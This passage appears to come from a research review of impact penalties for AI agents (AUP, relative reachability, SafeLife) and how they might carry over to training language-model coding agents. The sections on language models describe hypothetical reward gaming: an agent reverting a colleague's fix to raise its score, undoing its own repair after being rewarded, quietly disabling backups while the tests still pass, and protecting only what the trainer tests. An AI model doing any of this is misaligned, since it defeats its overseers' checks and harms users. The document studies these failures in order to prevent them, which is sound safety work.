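AUP's advantage over the starting-state penalty was greatest on levels that change on their own because they contain spawners. On two of the three static tasks, the cruder starting-state penalty prevented more damage than AUP, but agents trained with it earned less reward.

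These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. The main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on. Turner and colleagues were surprised that one auxiliary goal worked well and four or eight worked worse, and couldn't explain why. They also suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent towards the task, which could account for some of the extra reward. When they raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

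### Objections and replies

All of these methods except the starting-state penalty treat doing nothing as harmless. Amodei and colleagues had already noted that suddenly stopping is far from passive for a robot carrying a heavy box. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving this car could spill coffee in it without penalty, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but then somebody has to define a safe default for each kind of task.

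Lindner and colleagues also object that the amount of change is a poor guide to harm. In their example, a chemical plant's controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, so it would choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. No value of λ corrects this. A designer could choose auxiliary goals that depend on clean water or healthy workers, but choosing enough of them means listing what matters, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

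Another objection, raised in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), is that AUP and the future-task method preserve the agent's own options rather than other people's. Suppose an agent moves the only copy of a user's photographs to a folder that only the agent can open. The agent can still do everything it could do before, but the user has lost the photographs. Turner and colleagues would presumably reply that goals overlap, so most damage to other people's options also limits the agent's. That is plausible for a broken vase, but moving the photographs doesn't limit the agent.

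Researchers also disagree about how safely a designer can find the right penalty strength, λ. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned that a designer might lower the penalty a million times without effect, then skip the safe range with the next reduction and allow something dangerous. In the gridworlds, the useful range was easy to find. With AUP's scaling, an agent that earns 1 for reaching its goal and ends the run there gets 1 − λ, so it never finishes if λ is above 1. Nothing comparable is known for a powerful agent in the real world.

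### Effort, edit size and impact

Edit distance, as used in the reward for small code repairs, is a starting-state penalty because its baseline is the program the agent received. Subtracting the size of the reference repair doesn't change how it ranks two repairs of the same program. Counts of tokens and tool calls measure the agent's effort but don't measure how its actions changed the world.

Two changes to a 400-token program show how much these measures can differ. One replaces a 1 with a 0, which disables the nightly backups. The other adds 60 lines of validation, about 600 tokens, that never reject a valid input. The task's tests pass after either change.

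We can estimate impact using three follow-up goals: recovering recent records after a disk failure, adding a field to a form, and running the monthly report. Suppose an agent given the untouched program could achieve them with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.95, which add up to 2.80. After a month with the backups off, the first probability falls by 0.90 to 0.05, a change of 0.90 ÷ 2.80, or 0.32. The validation makes the form slightly harder to change, so the second probability falls by 0.02 to 0.88, a change of 0.02 ÷ 2.80, or 0.007.

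| Measure | Backups disabled | Validation added |
|---|---|---|
| Editing calls | 1 | 1 |
| Tokens of new code | 1 | 600 |
| Edit distance | 0.0025 | 0.60 |
| Impact after a month of inaction | 0.32 | 0.007 |
| Impact measured at once | 0 | 0.007 |

A penalty based on edit distance is 240 times as large for the validation as for disabling the backups. A penalty based on impact after a month is about 45 times smaller for the validation than for disabling the backups, and one based on the number of calls is the same for both.

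The last row of the table shows how an impact penalty can miss a harm. If the agent could start on the follow-up goals immediately, it would turn the backups on again and nothing would be lost. AUP without predictions misses this harm for the same reason that it misses the disabled off switch. Relative reachability would also give almost no penalty, because one more edit restores the original state. The damage happens only because the backups stay off unnoticed as time passes, so the measure has to include that time.

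Edit size still captures a burden that impact measures mostly ignore. Somebody has to read the 60 lines, and a thousand such repairs would add 60,000 lines to a project. Armstrong and Levinstein raise a similar concern about many AIs that each have a low impact but together have a large one. A trainer might reasonably penalize both edit size and impact, but a low score on one is not evidence of a low score on the other.

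### Which faults carry over to language models

The incentive to block other people's changes rarely arises in current training, because the agent usually works alone on a frozen copy of a repository. A starting-state penalty does little harm there, as on the still levels of SafeLife. In a shared project, however, a colleague might commit a fix while the agent is working. If the verifier compares the result with the original files, the agent could raise its reward by reverting the fix. The verifier could avoid this by comparing the result with a second copy of the project that includes the colleague's commit but not the agent's changes.

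A coding agent also has little reason to undo its own repair. The verifier usually runs the tests and measures the edit only after the agent has finished, so reverting the repair would make the tests fail. The problem returns if the agent receives its reward partway through and can keep editing, as the rescuing agent could after saving the vase.

But some reversals are desirable, like closing the front door after opening it. An agent that adds ten lines of debugging output should delete them before it submits. A penalty on the final edit rewards this cleanup, while a penalty per call discourages it, since deleting the lines takes another call. A designer could penalize only the intermediate changes that other people might see or act on, which would catch harmful reversals without discouraging cleanup.

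All-or-nothing checks are also insensitive to the size of the damage. Once an agent has made one forbidden change, the run has failed, and further damage doesn't increase the penalty. Edit distance has a milder version of the same fault because it can't exceed 1.

The danger of doing nothing mostly does not carry over to coding agents. A coding agent that stops leaves a half-finished patch, which is harmless until somebody merges it. The exception is an agent working on a live system, where stopping halfway through a database migration could be worse than either finishing or never starting.

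### Training a language model with an impact penalty

No published work seems to train a language-model agent with relative reachability, AUP or a similar impact penalty. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the risky effects of such agents' tools when evaluating a finished model, for example by having another model imitate the tools so that mistakes do no damage. The paper instead addresses these effects during training. Recent rewards for restraint still concern effort and form. *MiMo-V2.6*, a 2026 report on training a language model, describes penalties for long outputs, badly formatted outputs and tool-call errors, none of which would apply to a flawless call that deletes the wrong table.

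*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) is the closest work. It extends AUP's penalty from auxiliary goals to arbitrary scoring functions and uses the penalty to choose among a deployed agent's possible actions, without training the model.

A trainer could build a rough impact penalty out of follow-up tasks. After each run, the software would advance the clock in a copy of the environment and ask a second agent to restore a backup, run a report or change a form. It would repeat this in a copy that the first agent never touched. The penalty would be how much lower the second agent's success rate was in the first copy than in the untouched one. If the second agent had only the user's permissions, the penalty would also reflect any loss of the user's options, including access to the photographs. The trainer should keep some follow-up tasks out of training,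 since a model could learn to protect only what the trainer tests. Wainwright and Eckersley apply the same principle in SafeLife, where they rule out training penalties aimed specifically at the green cells.

The compute required would limit how small an effect such a penalty could detect. With eight attempts per prompt and three follow-up tasks, each prompt needs at least 24 extra runs. A handful of runs would be enough to detect a drop from 0.95 to 0.05, but distinguishing 0.90 from 0.88 would take thousands. The method could therefore detect disabled backups but not the slight burden of the added validation.

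Unlike most length penalties, an impact penalty should also apply to failed runs. Otherwise, an agent that fails its task and deletes a customer's records would earn a reward of 0, the same as one that fails harmlessly.

Penalizing failed runs for impact is less risky than penalizing them for length, because every attempt uses tokens but a careful attempt has almost no impact. Suppose an attempt has a 5% chance of success and λ is 0.67. If its impact is 0.007, its expected reward is about 0.045, still higher than the 0 for doing nothing. If it disables the backups, its expected reward is about −0.16.

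Dividing by the group's standard deviation would undermine this, as it does with small length penalties. If every attempt in a group failed, training would favour the attempts that had the least impact, however small the differences. The trainer could skip the division, or treat any impact below a small threshold as zero.
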